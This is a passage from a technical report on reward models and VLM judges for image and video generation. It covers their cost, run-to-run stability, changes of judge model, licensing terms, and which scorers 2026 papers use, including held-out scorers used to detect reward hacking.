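The 2-billion-parameter version does about as well as PickScore on the arena votes and 7 points better on the harder test. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters adds only 1.4 points there. The 9-billion-parameter RubricRM also came close to its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models that write long evaluations are still slower than a score head.

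Another way to save compute is to keep a mid-sized VLM and shorten its answer to one token, as Bhatnagar did. Larger VLMs improved the selection only a little. According to the two automatic judges, best-of-16 selection trailed the trained generator by 9.3 points with the 8-billion-parameter VLM, 6.2 points with a 14-billion one and 8.4 points with a 38-billion one. In one check, people saw a clearer benefit from the largest model, but Bhatnagar warns that part of it may be chance.

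*RewardVerse* (2026), a reward model for video, uses a rubric that depends only on the prompt, so it can save time by writing the rubric once and reusing it for every candidate video. On a single H20 card, scoring took about 1.7 seconds per video without a rubric and 2.0 seconds with one.

Researchers sometimes choose between VLM scorers on speed. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) used UnifiedReward to filter a large image collection because it could process images in large batches, although VisionReward agreed with people slightly more often (46.6% against 44.2%). The older, faster HPSv2 and ImageReward agreed with people 38.4% and 39.4% of the time.

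### Would a second run give the same score?

Like PickScore, HPSv3 has fixed weights and doesn't sample any text, so repeated runs give the same score apart from small rounding differences between machines. Its published accuracies on Pick-a-Pic can still disagree because the testing rules can differ. Ma and colleagues released HPSv3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to keep, change and redistribute it.

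A judge that writes its verdict usually samples its words at random, so its scores vary between runs. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, ran the same version of Gemini 3 Flash twice on the same 300 videos with the same questions and got average scores of 4.104 and 4.109. No generator changed tier, but the second run separated the tiers less clearly. In *TextEditBench* (2025), three runs of GPT-4o on the same edited images rarely differed by more than 0.3 percentage points.

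These are averages over many images, in which random errors cancel. A training run depends on single judgments, which are less stable, as Qwen3.5's repeated judgments of edited images showed. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) had six VLMs judge each image pair three times. Gemini's choices varied more when the question was about overall quality than about a single property.

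Scores for narrow categories also vary more than totals. *WorldCast* (2026), a benchmark of how well generators predict changes in a scene, generated and scored new images three times. GPT-Image-2's total score averaged 66.2 with a standard deviation of 0.53, which includes randomness from both the generator and the judge. In one category the standard deviation was 2.68, so a two-point lead there would mean very little, though it would be meaningful in the total.

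*ViGoR-Bench* (2026), which tests generators on visual reasoning problems, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge three times with and without reference solutions to compare against. The references substantially reduced both the variance and the error of its scores. This method works mostly for puzzles and edits, because an ordinary text-to-image prompt has no single correct picture.

### When the judge changes

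Providers replace their models every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones. Naming an exact version, as *WorldJen* did, keeps a benchmark's scores reproducible only while the provider still offers that version. Scores from the new judge are on a different scale. *WorldCast* scored the same images with three judges and found that GLM-5.3-Flash gave higher scores and Gemini 3.1 Pro lower ones, though the order of the generators stayed largely the same. Developers who want to compare a new generator with old ones therefore need to keep the old images and score all the images with the same judge.

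Changing the judge matters less when it answers specific yes-or-no questions. *TRACE-Bench* (2026) and *MDMR-Bench* (2026) both test generation from several reference pictures, with a checklist for each case. In *TRACE-Bench*, four judges from Google and OpenAI matched people's answers on 85.4% to 88.4% of the questions. The benchmark uses the older Gemini 2.5 Pro to save money. In *MDMR-Bench*, judges from three companies matched people's majority answers on 84.9% to 85.4%. Combining judges can also help. An ensemble raised agreement with people in *TRACE-Bench*, and *MultiBanana* (2025) averages scores from a GPT model and a Gemini model.

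The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the model. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL's average safety score for the same unsafe images was more than twice as high with a short instruction as with a detailed policy. A published score from a vision-language judge is therefore hard to interpret without the full prompt, while a CLIP-based scorer takes only the image and its caption.

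Providers of proprietary models have commonly barred customers, in their terms, from using the output to build competing models. Whether this covers an image scorer trained on a judge's verdicts, or a generator trained with those verdicts as rewards, depends on the wording and on what the provider sells. UnifiedReward-Flex and RubricRM both learned from text written by proprietary models, so a company that wants to build on them should check those models' terms as well as the licence of the released weights.

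### Which scorers developers use in 2026

Researchers now mostly use VLMs to check whether images match their prompts. The benchmarks described above used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5, and none relied on CLIP for its main score. According to their technical reports, the new image generators Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation and WeLM-Image also relied on VLM scorers.

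Research papers on training methods are more mixed. All of the papers in the table are from 2026.

| Paper | Rewards in training | Scorers used to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | CLIP, HPSv2.1, PickScore, GenEval, a check of written text | The same five |
| Wang and colleagues (UnifiedReward-Flex) | UnifiedReward-Flex, compared with HPSv2, PickScore, HPSv3 and earlier UnifiedReward models | Qwen3-VL-32B, GenEval, CLIP, PickScore, UnifiedReward, aesthetic predictor |
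| Liu and colleagues (DiNa-LRM) | HPSv3, DiNa-LRM | PickScore |
| *DiT-Reward* | HPSv3, DiT-Reward | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Ma and colleagues (HPSv3++) | HPSv3, HPSv3++ | People, GenEval, CLIP, HPSv2, aesthetic predictor |

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-following, also includes PickScore and ImageReward among its reward models, along with HPSv3 and a 27-billion-parameter version of UnifiedReward. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* moved furthest from CLIP by using Gemini 3 Flash's choices as the main reward. These papers are only examples, so they don't show what share of developers still use each scorer.

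CLIP-based scorers persist partly because new training methods need to be compared with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which used PickScore and HPSv2.1. An old reward is adequate for comparing how fast methods raise a given score. Liang and colleagues showed that their critic raised HPSv2.1 further than GRPO did (0.364 against 0.360 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium), a comparison that holds even if HPSv2.1 measures image quality poorly.

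The other remaining use of CLIP-based scorers is to check a generator trained with a different scorer. Liu and colleagues kept PickScore out of training and used it to watch for reward hacking, and Wang and colleagues tracked the CLIP score while training with UnifiedReward-Flex. The check fails if the generator is also trained on the scorer used to check it. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, training with PickScore raised the generator's PickScore from 22.70 to 23.78, the highest of all, but lowered its GenEval score from 62.2 to 58.8. Training with UnifiedReward-Flex raised PickScore to 23.42 and GenEval to 69.6.
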